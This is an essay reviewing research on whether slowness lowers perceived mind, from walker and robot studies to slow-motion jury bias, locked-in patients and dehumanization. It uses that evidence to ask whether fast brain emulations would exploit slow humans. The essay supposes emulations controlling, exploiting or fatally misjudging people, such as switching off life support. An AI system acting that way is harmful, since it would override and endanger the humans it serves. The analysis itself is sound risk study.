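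The more students liked a walker, the more agency they attributed to the walker (a correlation of 0.39). Liking had no detectable relationship with attributed experience (-0.03). This matches Kozak's result and fits the pilot study's pain ratings. All three suggest that people we dislike may seem less able to think and plan without seeming less able to feel.

This is only a correlation, and the students filled in about 45 minutes of questionnaires. Zhuzha worried that some of them might have answered without much thought, though they rated the walkers early on. Her null result deserves some weight, because it came from new films and a much broader set of questions about mind, but not enough to cancel the 2007 findings.

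### Robots

Hernandez and colleagues say their explanation may apply only to human targets, the only kind they tested. The original bias could still hold for robots and animals. Emulations would be looking at humans, so the halo studies are closer to their situation, but tests with robots could show whether speed affects attributed mind without a halo.

Few robot studies have tested this directly, and those that come closest don't show the 2007 pattern. In *The Effect of Robot Posture and Idle Motion on Spontaneous Emotional Contagion* (Casso, Li and colleagues, 2022), a small robot called Buddy told three sad stories to each of 15 students. While it talked, its head moved up and down once every 4, 12 or 16 seconds. The students thought Buddy more humanlike and more intelligent when its head moved slowly, but the speed of the head movement had no detectable effect on how likeable Buddy seemed.

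If that is right, speed can change how intelligent a robot seems without changing how much people like it, which we would not expect from a halo effect. But slow movement suits a sad story, so Buddy might have seemed more intelligent because its movements matched its words. A cheerful story might have given the opposite result. With only 15 students, the study could also have missed an effect on how much they liked Buddy.

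People may also take slowness in a robot as a sign of care. In *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018), "careful", "cautious" and "deliberate" were among the 15 words people used most often for slow robot movements, but not for fast ones. *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design* (2025) reports that a robot arm seemed more intelligent when it paused longer before lifting an object, and more alive when it withdrew faster afterwards. But only ten people took part, and with roughly forty comparisons, chance alone would produce about two results as strong as these.

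More recently, in *Paths of Perception*, Nikolovska adjusted how a robot called Pepper moved around people, based on what people said they expected of it. Early ratings suggest that the changes made it seem more alive and natural. She changed its speed along with other things, such as its path and its distance from people, so the ratings don't show the effect of speed alone.

None of these studies had people rate how much mind the same robot had at human speed and at speeds several times slower and faster. Nor does anyone seem to have replicated the 2007 experiments in a published, preregistered study, where researchers commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data. That is a serious gap for a finding almost twenty years old, particularly as the blob study's result was only just statistically significant.

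### Waiting for a reply

Emulations might deal with people mostly through messages, in which case they would notice slow replies more than slow movements. Researchers have studied reply speed in chatbots, where they can add a delay without changing the program that writes the answer.

In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to do writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before starting each reply. People rated the answers as less thoughtful after the shortest wait (5.76 out of 7) than after the longer ones (6.09 and 6.11). Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the chatbot was thinking. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, and 7% found the wait frustrating or otherwise unpleasant.

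These people were rating answers, which can seem thoughtful even if nobody believes the chatbot has a mind. The effect was also small, explaining about 4% of the variation in ratings. But slower replies made the chatbot seem to think more, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the worry about emulations were right.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) studied how people respond to chatbots that display their "thinking" before they answer. Participants also took the time spent thinking as a sign of effort. When the chatbot offered emotional support, some felt it was pausing to think about them and their needs.

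Other studies have found that delays can make a chatbot seem less human, depending on what its users expect. In *Faster is Not Always Better*, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues found that chatbots seemed more human when they took longer over more complex messages. The same group then ran a lab experiment with 202 people. In *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction* (2022), they report that delayed replies strengthened the sense of personal contact for people who had never used a chatbot, but weakened it for those who had.

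The researchers suggest that novices could only compare the chatbot with people, who need time to read and type, while experienced users had learned to expect instant answers. By the same logic, an emulation that had just left ordinary human life might find slow replies natural. After years of talking mainly to other fast emulations, it might find slow replies cold or off-putting. But an emulation that remembered it was writing to a biological human could still adjust its expectations.

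Emulations would face far longer delays than any in these experiments. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a human would have to reply within a fiftieth of a second to keep the emulation's wait to 20 subjective seconds. After a subjective week, even a patient emulation would probably stop assuming that the human had been thinking hard the whole time.

### Why the difference matters

If slow people are merely less likeable, Step 3 of the argument about emulations is wrong as it stands, because observers don't necessarily see less mind in them. But an emulation that disliked people might still care less about them, and so could still reach Step 5.

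But disliking humans and seeing them as mindless would lead to different kinds of harm. An emulation that disliked a man would still expect him to have plans, to object if it cheated him, and to remember a broken promise. It could bargain with him, and it might restrain itself because it knew he could suffer. It might also be spiteful, since spite only makes sense towards someone who can be upset by it. An emulation that thought he had no mind would have no reason for spite, but it wouldn't think to ask what he wanted before knocking down his house.

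How far dislike would spread depends on what causes it. Hernandez and colleagues suggest two causes: people moving at odd speeds seem abnormal, and they seem unlike the viewer. Emulations might have nothing against a crowd in which everyone is equally slow if the cause is abnormality, but they would dislike the whole crowd if it is unlikeness. Zhuzha's students did not think walkers who matched their own pace were any more like them, which is weak evidence against unlikeness as the cause, at least at ordinary speeds.

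Either way, playing back recordings at a natural speed would remove the cue, but it would do less to change the reputation of slow people as a group. Zhuzha also asked her students to imagine a typical slow walker and a typical fast one, and they attributed less mind to the slow one, by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. These beliefs had no detectable effect on how they rated the walkers they saw. She suggests that the students pictured the fast walker as on top of their work and the slow one as a procrastinator. Emulations that rarely looked at biological humans would have little besides such beliefs to judge them by.

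## Slow-motion film and time-lapse plants

An emulation that watched a person in real time would see something much like slow-motion film. In the experiments so far, people who moved slowly seemed less capable or less likeable. Studies of slow-motion replays in courtrooms and sport seem to conflict with this, since viewers often think an act of violence was more deliberate when they see it slowed down.

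### A shooting at less than half speed

In a Pennsylvania murder case, John Lewis's lawyers argued that slowed surveillance footage had given jurors a false impression that he planned to shoot. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?*, the prosecution replied that the jurors had also seen the footage at normal speed, and that a timer on the slowed version showed how much time had really passed. The state's Supreme Court rejected Lewis's appeal.

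Caruso, Burns and Converse (2016), in *Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, tested whether the lawyers were right. In their first experiment, participants imagined they were jurors and watched five seconds of real surveillance video in which a robber shoots a shop clerk. Some saw it at normal speed and others 2.25 times slower, about the same slowdown as at Lewis's trial. A timer on the screen showed the true elapsed time. The participants then judged whether the robber had meant to kill and how much time he seemed to have had to assess the situation before he fired.

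On a scale from 0 to 100, normal-speed viewers rated the time he had at 55 and slow-motion viewers at 69, according to Chicago Booth's *CBR Briefing #64*. The slow-motion viewers were also more likely to think he had meant to kill. To estimate how this might affect verdicts, the researchers simulated twelve-person juries drawn from each group. Of 1,000 normal-speed juries, 39 were unanimous that he had meant to kill, compared with 150 of 1,000 slow-motion juries.

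That is almost a fourfold difference, but individual opinions differed much less. If jurors make up their minds independently, 39 unanimous juries in 1,000 imply that about 76% of normal-speed viewers thought he meant to kill, and 150 imply that about 85% of slow-motion viewers did. The gap between juries is much larger because all twelve jurors must agree. Real jurors would also argue with each other, which the simulated ones did not.

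The first four experiments involved 1,610 people but only two films. Three used the shooting, and the fourth used a helmet-to-helmet tackle in American football. In four more experiments, with 2,737 people, Caruso and colleagues showed some viewers both speeds, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Simulated juries that had seen both versions were still about 55% more likely to reach a unanimous first-degree murder verdict than those that had seen only the normal-speed version.

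### Referees

Professional referees might resist the effect because they watch replays as part of their job. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, Spitz, Moors and colleagues (2018) asked 88 elite football referees from five European countries to judge 60 real tackles. Each referee saw half at normal speed and half at quarter speed.

The referees gave harsher punishments when they watched tackles in slow motion. In Spitz and colleagues' statistical model, a typical referee gives a red card for a typical yellow-card tackle about 6% of the time at normal speed and 13% in slow motion. But slow motion made no detectable difference to how often referees agreed with an expert panel (63% against 61%). The researchers didn't ask about intent, so the referees may have thought the slowed tackles were more dangerous rather than more deliberate.

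In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, Mather and Breivik (2020) did ask about intent, showing 60 incidents to 80 officials from the top two English divisions, again at normal and quarter speed. The officials called 54% of the incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56% at normal speed, a difference that chance could easily explain. Slow motion instead seemed to sharpen their judgments. Incidents that had earned a yellow card on the field looked less deliberate when slowed, and red-card incidents looked more deliberate.

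Spitz and colleagues showed the same stretch of play at both speeds, so the slow clips lasted four times as long. Mather and Breivik made every clip last six seconds, so the slow ones left out most of the build-up to the foul and its aftermath. Those cuts could have hidden a small increase in judged intent, or the longer viewing time could have produced some of the harsher judgments in the earlier study. On this evidence, slow motion does not reliably make experts see more intent, and the evidence for an effect on ordinary viewers looks stronger.

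### Why slowing an action can make it look deliberate

Caruso and colleagues think slow motion makes viewers feel the person had longer to act. When the video is slowed 2.25 times, the five seconds before the shooting last about eleven, which feels long enough for the robber to have changed his mind. Viewers felt this even when they knew how much time had really passed, according to Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict*.

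Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023), in *Slow motion bias*, tested whether telling viewers the exact slowdown would reduce the bias. Two groups watched four basketball fouls at normal, half and quarter speed, with the speed labelled for only one group. Fouls seemed more intentional at quarter speed than at normal speed, and the increase was about the same in both groups. When the researchers extended the sample from the planned 40 people to 102, the labelled group rated intent lower at every speed, but the ratings still rose as the film slowed.

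Participants who felt that the players had more time to plan also rated the fouls as more intentional (a correlation of 0.57). Their estimates of how many seconds the action really took had no detectable correlation with their ratings of intent. So people may know roughly how long something lasted and still judge intent by how long it felt. This evidence is limited because the participants rated intent and felt time together and may have tried to keep their answers consistent. The effect was also small, and all four fouls came from one match.

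A New Jersey court has suggested that judges might tell jurors that slow motion can make an action seem more intentional, according to Temple Law. If Hüttner's finding holds up, such a warning may not do much, because the labels in the study gave a more precise warning and still did not remove the bias.

Slow motion can also make violence look milder. According to *Slow motion in films and video clips*, slowing the footage of police officers beating Rodney King, a Black motorist, after a traffic stop made the beating look less harmful and made King look more active. This is an analysis of one famous case rather than an experiment, but it matters for emulations because it concerns how the victim appears. An emulation watching a person get hit might see the blow as gentle.

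### Judging an act and judging a mind

These results don't necessarily conflict with timescale bias, even though something has to have a mind to intend anything. Viewers judge intent for a single act, so they can decide that a robber meant to shoot without thinking him clever.

The viewers also saw different kinds of slowness. The pedestrians in the 2007 study really were walking slowly, so viewers could take their pace as a sign of what they were like. The robber was moving at an ordinary speed, and viewers knew the film had been slowed. His apparent slowness wasn't evidence of his abilities, but it still affected how much time he seemed to have had to think.

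Some of the conflict remains. Viewers in the 2007 robot study rated, among other things, how intentional the figure's behaviour seemed, and the slow versions scored lower overall. Perhaps slowness has a different effect when viewers are unsure whether something can have intentions. The amount of slowing may matter too, since the slowest robot films ran at a fourteenth of normal speed and the violent clips at no less than a quarter. Viewers might see more intent when an action is slowed a little and less when it is slowed a lot. Nobody seems to have tested the same human action across that range.

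The timescale halo could also explain part of the result. It predicts that people who move at unusual speeds will seem worse, and shooting a clerk on purpose is worse than shooting him in a panic. Showing viewers a slowed rescue would help separate the two explanations. The rescue should look more deliberate, and therefore more admirable, if viewers respond to how much time the rescuer seems to have, but the rescuer should get less credit if they simply dislike slow movement.

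Like the viewers of the shooting, an emulation would know that people are not slow by their own standards. But it would see them at that speed all the time, and it would have the rest of its own life to compare them with. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a driver who takes a second and a half to brake would seem to have had 25 minutes to think about it. If the emulation judged by the time it felt pass, it might blame him for not stopping sooner. This unfairness would not depend on seeing him as mindless, but it could still make the emulation care less about what happened to him.

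### Plants at a thousand times life speed

Dennett and Critch both compared slow humans to plants. Plants make a useful test because film can speed them up. Most plants move too slowly for us to see, though a few are quick, such as *Mimosa pudica*, whose leaves fold when touched.

A time-lapse camera takes pictures at long intervals and plays them back in quick succession. On film, the tip of a climbing plant sweeps around in wide loops until it meets a support, then winds itself around it. This can look like groping for a handhold. A young sunflower follows the sun from east to west and swings back overnight, a 24-hour cycle. If the camera takes a picture every 42 seconds and the film plays at 24 pictures a second, the plant appears to move about 1,000 times faster than in life and completes the cycle in 86 seconds.

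At a speed ratio of 1,000, people would look faster to an emulation than that sunflower looks to us. The sun crosses the sky at 15 degrees an hour, so a flower following it turns a quarter of a degree a minute. A person who turns his head through a right angle in half a second would seem to the emulation to turn at about 11 degrees a minute, which is over forty times as fast as the flower and almost twice as fast as the minute hand of a clock. His head would seem to turn as slowly as the sunflower only at a speed ratio of about 43,000.

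The people who rated plants in the 2007 study attributed very little mind to them. If slowness were the main reason, time-lapse film should raise the ratings. No published experiment seems to test this, or to measure whether viewers become more reluctant to harm a plant. Researchers could easily run one by showing some people a climbing plant at normal speed and others the same plant in time-lapse, then asking both groups how much mind it has and how they would feel about cutting it down. Nature documentaries wouldn't isolate the effect of speed, because they add music and a narrator who may talk about the plant as if it had plans.

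Botanists' views suggest that slowness is only part of why people see plants as mindless. *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a 2026 review, traces the view of plants as passive back to Aristotle. It also describes how scientists long defined behaviour in terms of voluntary movement, a nervous system and central processing of information, which excluded plants for more than one reason. Charles Darwin published a book on plant movement in 1880, yet experts still disagree about whether plants are intelligent. Castiello (2023) acknowledges this disagreement in *Plant Intelligence from a Comparative Psychology Perspective*, though he thinks plants obviously are intelligent. The sceptics know that plants move, so slowness is probably not their main reason for doubt.

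People can also see a mind in a plant without seeing it move. The German thinker Gustav Fechner, the subject of *G. T. Fechner (1848)*, argued that plants were sentient decades before anyone could watch them in time-lapse. He found character in their shapes, and thought a strong man naturally reminds us of an oak and a vain lady of a tulip. These likenesses are poor evidence that plants have minds. But if someone can find a personality in a flower's shape, an emulation should be able to find one in a human face, even if a smile takes half an hour to form.

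### Playing people back at their own speed

An emulation could record people and play the film back at a speed that looks natural, as time-lapse does for plants. A flick-book of photographs can do the same for a patient whose gestures are too slow to make sense of. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a recording of someone's day would take the emulation 24 subjective hours to watch, or 86 clock seconds. An ordinary camera would be enough, because the film only has to look smooth at normal speed.

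The emulation would have to wait 2.7 subjective years for the day to finish, but it could start watching the recording before then. It could also record many people at once. In the time it takes one person to live through a day, an emulation that did nothing else could watch the full day of about a thousand people, one after another. Fast minds would therefore have plenty of natural-looking human company, and would also be very good at surveillance.

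Playback doesn't make conversation possible. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to answer each of an emulation's twenty questions. For him, this would be an ordinary chat of a few minutes with a partner who always replied at once. The emulation would wait almost three subjective hours for each answer and over two days in total. It could watch each completed answer at normal speed, so the exchange would be more like sending video letters. Afterwards it could watch the whole conversation without the gaps, but it could no longer change what it had said.

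No one has tested whether watching sped-up recordings would correct any bias fast minds might have against slow ones. The closest evidence is that viewers in Caruso's study showed less bias when they also saw the film at normal speed. Some bias remained, but those viewers had also watched the slow version, whereas an emulation could avoid watching people live. Hüttner and colleagues' findings also suggest that changing the film's speed is more promising than labelling it.

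Sperl notes in *From slow motion to time lapse* that people are not very sensitive to changes in video speed, so an emulation in a hurry could probably watch people at slightly faster than normal speed without finding them strange.

A more serious limit is that the emulation has to want to watch recordings of humans, and one that already thought of humans as objects would have no reason to. Designers could reduce this problem by making natural-speed playback the default, so that an emulation would have to choose to see people in slow motion.

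Some jobs would still need live viewing, and in some of them it would be an advantage. If an old man tripped on the stairs, an emulation looking after him would have several subjective minutes to work out how to help before he landed. A guard would also need to watch live to stop a fight, but it could let a second emulation judge whether a prisoner had hit someone on purpose. The second emulation, which had never seen the five-second scuffle slowed, could watch a recording of it at normal speed. Even if it thought about it for a subjective hour, the prisoner would wait less than four seconds for the decision.

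## Patients whose slowness or stillness hid a working mind

Viewers in the film experiments judged strangers after a few seconds or minutes. Hospital staff have far longer with their patients, yet some have taken months to notice that a patient was conscious. These cases are less controlled than experiments, but they show how such a mistake can last and what ends it.

### A man wiping his nose

In 1966 the neurologist Oliver Sacks began working at Beth Abraham, a hospital for chronic illness in the Bronx. Dozens of its patients had survived encephalitis lethargica, a "sleepy sickness" that spread around the world between 1917 and 1928. It killed about a third of the people who caught it and left some survivors with an extreme form of parkinsonism, which slowed or froze them, sometimes for decades. Sacks later wrote about the patients at Beth Abraham in his book *Awakenings*.

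Sacks (2004), in *Speed*, describes a patient, Miron V., who used to sit in the hallway outside Sacks's office. He seemed motionless, often with his right arm raised a little above his knee or near his face. When Sacks asked about these frozen poses, Miron replied indignantly that he was just wiping his nose. Sacks wondered if this was a joke. One morning, Sacks took about twenty photographs over a few hours and stapled them into a flick-book, which showed that Miron really was wiping his nose, "a thousand times more slowly than normal".

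This is also the speed ratio Hanson expects, so Miron's arm moved about as slowly as a human arm would seem to move to a typical emulation. The figure is only rough. At a thousandth of normal speed, three hours of photographs would cover about eleven seconds of ordinary movement, which is longer than it usually takes to wipe a nose.

The story also rests on Sacks's word, though he recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he took a camera when he saw these patients. In December 2025 The New Yorker published a critical article by Rachel Aviv about his case studies. After reading it, a psychiatrist concluded in Psychiatric Times (2026) that Sacks seemed to have cared too much about literary presentation and too little about dry scientific analysis.

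Even if every detail of the story is right, Sacks never thought Miron was mindless. He asked Miron a question and expected an answer. He mistakenly thought Miron was holding a pose when Miron was in the middle of doing something. Sacks doesn't record what the rest of the staff believed about Miron before or after the flick-book. The Believer's *Blockage and Release*, an extract from Lawrence Weschler's memoir of Sacks, describes the patients as spending decades in a "seemingly vegetative stupor" while the hospital warehoused them. That suggests nobody expected much of them, but Weschler was writing long afterwards and wasn't reporting the views of particular nurses or doctors.

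In 1969 Sacks gave most of the frozen patients L-dopa, a drug that raises the level of dopamine, which the brain needs for normal movement and thought. At first many of them moved freely at a normal speed. But the illness could slow perception as well as movement, so the patients' minds had not always been running normally before the drug. Sacks showed a patient called Hester Y. the Necker cube, a line drawing that most people see flip between two orientations every few seconds. She might see it flip every minute or two when she was slowed, and several times a second when the drug had sped her up.

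Neither Hester nor Miron could tell how unusual their speed was until they returned to normal, and Sacks sometimes had to show them a film or tape to convince them. Biological humans would have even less reason to feel slow, since everyone around them would move at the same pace.

Sacks thought that people with very severe Tourette's syndrome might be the closest we have to speeded-up beings. When he asked an artist called Shane F. to reach for something as quickly as he could, Shane's hand easily moved at seven metres per second, compared with about 4.5 for ordinary people. Sacks writes that people like Shane may find everyone else "unbearably slow", but he reports no case in which a fast patient took slow people for objects. However, Shane was only about one and a half times as fast as other people, far short of 1,000 times.

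### Locked-in syndrome

People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but can hardly move. The usual cause is a stroke in the brainstem that cuts the brain off from the muscles. Most can still blink and move their eyes up and down, but have no other way to respond.

*The locked-in syndrome* (2002) reports a survey of 44 members of a French association for people with the condition. They had waited an average of 79 days for a diagnosis, but it usually came around the middle of the second month, so a few very long delays probably raised the average. In just over half of the cases, a relative was the first to realize that the patient was aware.

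Not all of this delay was a mistake, because some patients are in a coma at first, with no awareness to find, and only later wake into the locked-in state. But the survey could only include people who were eventually diagnosed. It left out patients who died first or whose doctors never found out they were aware, so it understates the problem.

Patients can hear what people say around them during the delay. One could hear the doctors tell the patient's mother to expect a death and ask her whether to turn off life support.

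Relatives may be the first to notice that a patient is conscious because they spend hours at the bedside. Nurses and therapists also often notice before physicians do, according to *Improving the clinical assessment of consciousness*. But doctors may dismiss a sign of consciousness if they have already decided what it means. In one account, Maria told the medical team that Jose, who had had a stroke, was moving a finger. The doctors put it down to the muscle spasms typical of patients in a vegetative state, who are awake but show no awareness. Maria kept insisting, and four months after the stroke the team tested him again and found that he could hear, understand, reason and move the finger at will.

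Doctors can be wrong for much longer than that. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* describes one such patient and notes that clinicians still find it very hard to tell a reflex from a deliberate movement. The problem extends beyond locked-in syndrome. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* reports that some studies have found misdiagnosis rates as high as 43% among people whose consciousness seems impaired after a head injury. Non-specialists make the most mistakes.

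Brain recordings can detect awareness in patients who cannot move. Researchers look for signals such as the P300, a wave that appears roughly a third of a second after someone notices a sound or image that stands out. In one study of suspected locked-in syndrome, they found it in all four people, which supported the diagnosis. Jarrett (2009), in *Detecting consciousness in a totally locked-in patient*, reports that Caroline Schnakers used bedside recordings to detect consciousness in a 21-year-old woman who was in a coma-like state after a stroke. These tests are more likely to miss awareness than to find awareness that isn't there, so a negative result is only weak evidence that a patient is unaware. Diagnosis can still take weeks, according to StatPearls' *Locked-in Syndrome*, a clinical reference updated in 2023.

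### What changed after the diagnosis

Once doctors know that a patient is conscious, they can ask questions and agree with the patient on a code for the answers. Merck recommends communication training and advises that patients make their own decisions about care, because they can think normally. A patient who had to listen while others discussed turning off life support can then take part in that decision.

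The people in the French survey had lived with the condition for about six years on average. Of those who answered, 81% met friends at least twice a month and 73% enjoyed going out. Nearly half reported a good mood, and 12.5% felt depressed. But 47% were getting no treatment of any kind, although their doctors had known for years that they were conscious.

Doctors can recognize that a patient has a working mind and still consider limiting life-sustaining treatment. *Diagnostic and ethical challenges in disorders of consciousness and locked-in syndrome* reports a survey in which each of 503 German neurologists read one of three invented cases. Of those who read the locked-in case, 94% diagnosed it correctly. Among these, 91% would consider limiting life-sustaining treatment, compared with 92% of the neurologists who correctly diagnosed a vegetative state.

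So these neurologists were about as willing to consider limiting treatment for a patient with a working mind as for one who showed no awareness. This needn't mean they cared less about the conscious patient's life, since a conscious patient may want to refuse treatment. The neurologists said that working out patients' wishes was among the hardest parts of these cases. Most would limit resuscitation, but only a minority considered limiting artificial feeding. Only about one in six of the invited neurologists took part, and their views may have been unusual.

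Jean-Dominique Bauby, a Frenchman with locked-in syndrome, dictated a memoir by blinking when someone reciting the alphabet reached the right letter. The book describes how insensitive some healthcare workers were towards him, according to MedLink.

### Talking at ten words a minute

Anyone who talks with a person using a communication device already knows that the person has something to say. The user chooses letters, words or stored phrases, and many devices then speak them aloud. *Telling tales* puts ordinary speech at 125 to 185 words a minute. People who select letters or words directly manage 8 to 10, and word prediction and similar aids raise this to 12 to 18. Users who have to wait while the device steps through the options manage only about two. *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Advances* also gives 8 to 10 words a minute for devices that follow the user's gaze.

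Device users therefore communicate about 7 to 90 times more slowly than other people talk. An emulation running at five times human speed would hear ordinary speech at 25 to 37 words per subjective minute, which is faster than any of these devices allows. At 1,000 times human speed, it would wait five to eight subjective minutes for each word.

One experiment came close to isolating the effect of delay. Researchers took recorded conversations of three people who spoke through devices that stored whole sentences. The pauses before they spoke averaged 16 seconds, and the researchers replaced them with pauses averaging 2, 6 or 10 seconds. Twenty-eight people then rated how competently the device users communicated. Ratings rose as the pauses got shorter, and the original recordings were rated lowest.

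The same person seemed less competent merely because the reply came later. This is strong evidence that slowness alone can lower people's opinion of someone they know to be human, though it comes from only three speakers. *Variables Affecting Perceived Communicative Competence of Adult AAC Users* (Thompson, 2009), a student review of four studies, concluded more cautiously that pause length and message length "may influence" these judgments. None of this suggests that the listeners doubted that the users had minds.

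This result is the opposite of the one for the chatbot, whose answers seemed more thoughtful after a wait of 9 or 20 seconds. Listeners may allow a machine time to compute but expect a person to answer at the pace of conversation, where a silence of more than three seconds already feels awkward. If so, an emulation could judge a slow human more harshly than a slow program because it knows the human is a person.

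### Slowness mixed with illness and prejudice

Outside that experiment, it is hard to tell how much slowness matters. In *Social and Cognitive Impressions of Adults Who Do and Do Not Stutter*, listeners heard recordings of people reading aloud. They thought the people who stuttered were slower, more anxious and, as with the slow walkers, both less likeable and lower in cognitive ability. The speakers were reading, so their choice of words can't explain the difference. But the listeners also found the stuttered speech less fluent, less natural and harder to understand, and they may already have had prejudices about stuttering.

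The type of communication device can also affect people's attitudes. *The effects of information and augmentative communication technique on attitudes* (1991) used films of a nonspeaking adult in conversation. Students judged the adult more favourably when a device spoke the words aloud than when the adult used an alphabet board or no aid, perhaps because a spoken sentence sounds more like ordinary conversation, whatever its speed. Other researchers found no such advantage for electronic aids when they asked nine- and ten-year-olds about a child.

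The table compares these groups with healthy people as an emulation would see them at a speed ratio of 1,000.

| Group | Outward signs of thought | Speed of thought | What else could mislead an observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks's frozen patients | Up to about 1,000 times slower | Slowed, by an uncertain amount | Severe illness, decades in hospital |
| Locked-in patients | Almost none except eye movements | About normal | A recent brain injury |
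| Device users | About 7 to 90 times fewer words a minute | Often normal | Visible disability, an artificial voice |
| Healthy people, as an emulation sees them | 1,000 times slower | 1,000 times slower | Usually nothing |

The locked-in cases are weak evidence for timescale bias, though they are the most shocking. Many people who lie still after a severe stroke are unconscious, so it is sensible for a doctor to take stillness as a bad sign. The doctor's mistake is not looking hard enough for signs that the patient is conscious. An emulation looking at a healthy person wouldn't have the same excuse, because the speed ratio would fully explain why the person seemed still.

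### What an emulation would already know

Doctors and nurses had known human beings all their lives and still missed conscious patients, so familiarity with people is not enough to prevent the mistake. But once someone found a movement the patient could control, it was hard to keep believing that the patient was unconscious.

Those doctors had to learn that their patients were conscious, but an emulation would already know that healthy people are, and it would remember being one. In the 1860s Karl Ernst von Baer worked out how the world would look to a creature that took in 1,000 times as many events per second as we do. In William James's retelling, which Sacks quotes, the movements of living things would be "inferred, not seen". An emulation could easily make that inference, so it would be unlikely to conclude that humans in general have no minds.

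The listeners who rated device users are a better guide to what a fast emulation would get wrong. They knew they were judging people, but gave lower ratings when the pauses were longer. An emulation with the same habit would believe that humans are conscious but also think them rather incompetent. Reminding it that humans have minds would not help much, because it would already believe that.

A fast emulation could still be wrong about a particular person. At a speed ratio of 1,000, a human breath lasts about an hour for the emulation, and a blink lasts a few minutes. A woman who had fainted in her chair would look much the same, for a long time, as a woman thinking about her answer. An emulation running a hospital ward could confuse the two unless it used recordings or medical sensors.

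Such a mistake might be brief for the patient. If the emulation took 79 days of its own time to discover the mistake, less than two hours would have passed on the ward. But the emulation would have had those 79 days to make decisions about her, and it might have decided to switch off her life support.

Mistakes of this kind often ended because someone kept looking, as Maria did. That would take a fast mind a long time, since ten minutes at a bedside would last a subjective week. Many of the first emulations would have reasons to make the effort, because they would have parents, partners or children who were still biological. Those reasons might weaken with time. At this speed ratio, an emulation would live through a century in about five weeks. If it stopped calling its brother, he might barely have noticed by the time it had gone a hundred subjective years without speaking to him.

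## Whether denying mind leads to harm

An emulation does little harm by losing touch with its brother, or by thinking humans are dim but leaving them alone. The worry about fast emulations comes true only if seeing less mind in people also reduces moral concern for them (Step 4), and reduced concern makes them easier to exploit (Step 5). Psychologists have tested both ideas, though the victims in their studies were mostly strangers, criminals, enemies and farm animals rather than slow people.

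### Which part of a mind protects someone

The distinction between agency and experience comes from online surveys described in *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). People compared pairs drawn from 13 characters, including a baby, an adult man, a frog, a family dog, a robot, a dead woman, God and a man in a persistent vegetative state. Each survey covered one question, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, and the psychologists analysed 2,399 completed surveys.

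Ratings of hunger, fear, pain and pleasure tended to go together, and the psychologists called this group "experience". Ratings of self-control, morality, memory and planning formed the other group, "agency". God, for example, scored high on agency and low on experience.

Other people judged which character it would pain them more to harm. Their reluctance to harm a character correlated strongly with its experience (0.85) but only weakly with its agency (0.26). Judgments about who deserved punishment for causing a death showed the reverse, correlating at 0.82 with agency and 0.22 with experience. If emulations judge the same way, they might think a slow man can hardly plan and still hate the idea of hurting him.

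In the survey, people's choices about which character to save from destruction or make happy were related to both agency and experience. Fast emulations might therefore avoid deliberately injuring a slow human who seemed to have lost his agency, but give him low priority for rescue.

These correlations are based on just 13 characters, so the true correlation between agency and reluctance to harm could be anywhere from about -0.3 to 0.7. The two groups also overlap; being conscious, for instance, belonged about equally to both. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) argue in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* that it was premature to conclude from the survey that people divide mental life into these two parts.

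*Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind* gives some support to the idea that experience matters most. In its experiment, people who attributed more feeling to animals were less willing to harm them for human benefit, independently of any effect of agency. But the researchers' attempt to change people's views had only an indirect effect on willingness to harm, through attributed feeling. They could not rule out that it had no overall effect.

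### What a slow person would lose

People show agency in what they do over time, and a fast emulation would see very little of that. If a woman took five seconds to cross a room and close a window, an emulation running 1,000 times faster would watch her for 83 subjective minutes. For most of that time, it might not know what she was trying to do.

People believe that babies and dogs can feel pain without having to see them carry out a plan. An emulation would know that humans can feel pain, and it would remember having a body that hurt. This may be why the students in the halo pilot thought slow walkers were at least as capable of feeling pain as ordinary walkers.

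To a fast emulation, a human's signs of pain would slow down along with everything else. A half-second wince would seem to last eight minutes, and a live scream would be too low-pitched to hear. The emulation might believe that the person was suffering but feel little sympathy.

Someone with little agency and plenty of experience would resemble a child. Gray and Wegner (2009) point out in *Moral typecasting* that people hold children less responsible than adults but think them more vulnerable to harm. An emulation that saw biological humans this way would have a reason to protect them but also to make decisions for them, as parents who protect their daughter also control her money. An emulation with the same control over an adult could exploit him while believing that it was looking after him.

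### Harm for money and harm as punishment

Exploiting someone means harming them, or ignoring harm to them, for gain. People also harm others they think deserve it. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) ran five online experiments with Americans to test whether dehumanization contributes to both kinds of harm. They used "dehumanization" to mean failing to recognize someone's capacity to think, feel and have emotions such as love and anger, which is close to the sense that matters for emulations.

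In the first, 187 people rated their approval of certain harmful practices and how much mind the victims had. Those who attributed less mind to sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of buying sweatshop goods and experimenting on animals (a correlation of -0.39). People's approval of killing murderers and enemy soldiers was not correlated with how much mind they attributed to those victims (-0.01).

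The second experiment used drone strikes for both kinds of harm. Approval of strikes that also killed innocent Iraqi civilians was higher among people who attributed less mind to the civilians (-0.34). For strikes that killed terrorists, attributed mind made no detectable difference.

The two experiments had different results on which part of the mind matters. Approval of strikes that killed civilians was most closely related to seeing the civilians as less capable of feeling, love and compassion, which fits the 2007 survey. But approval of sweatshops and animal experiments was related to seeing less agency (-0.41) at least as strongly as to seeing less experience (-0.35). If agency matters that much, slow people would be more exposed to exploitation, because agency is what fast emulations seem most likely to deny them.

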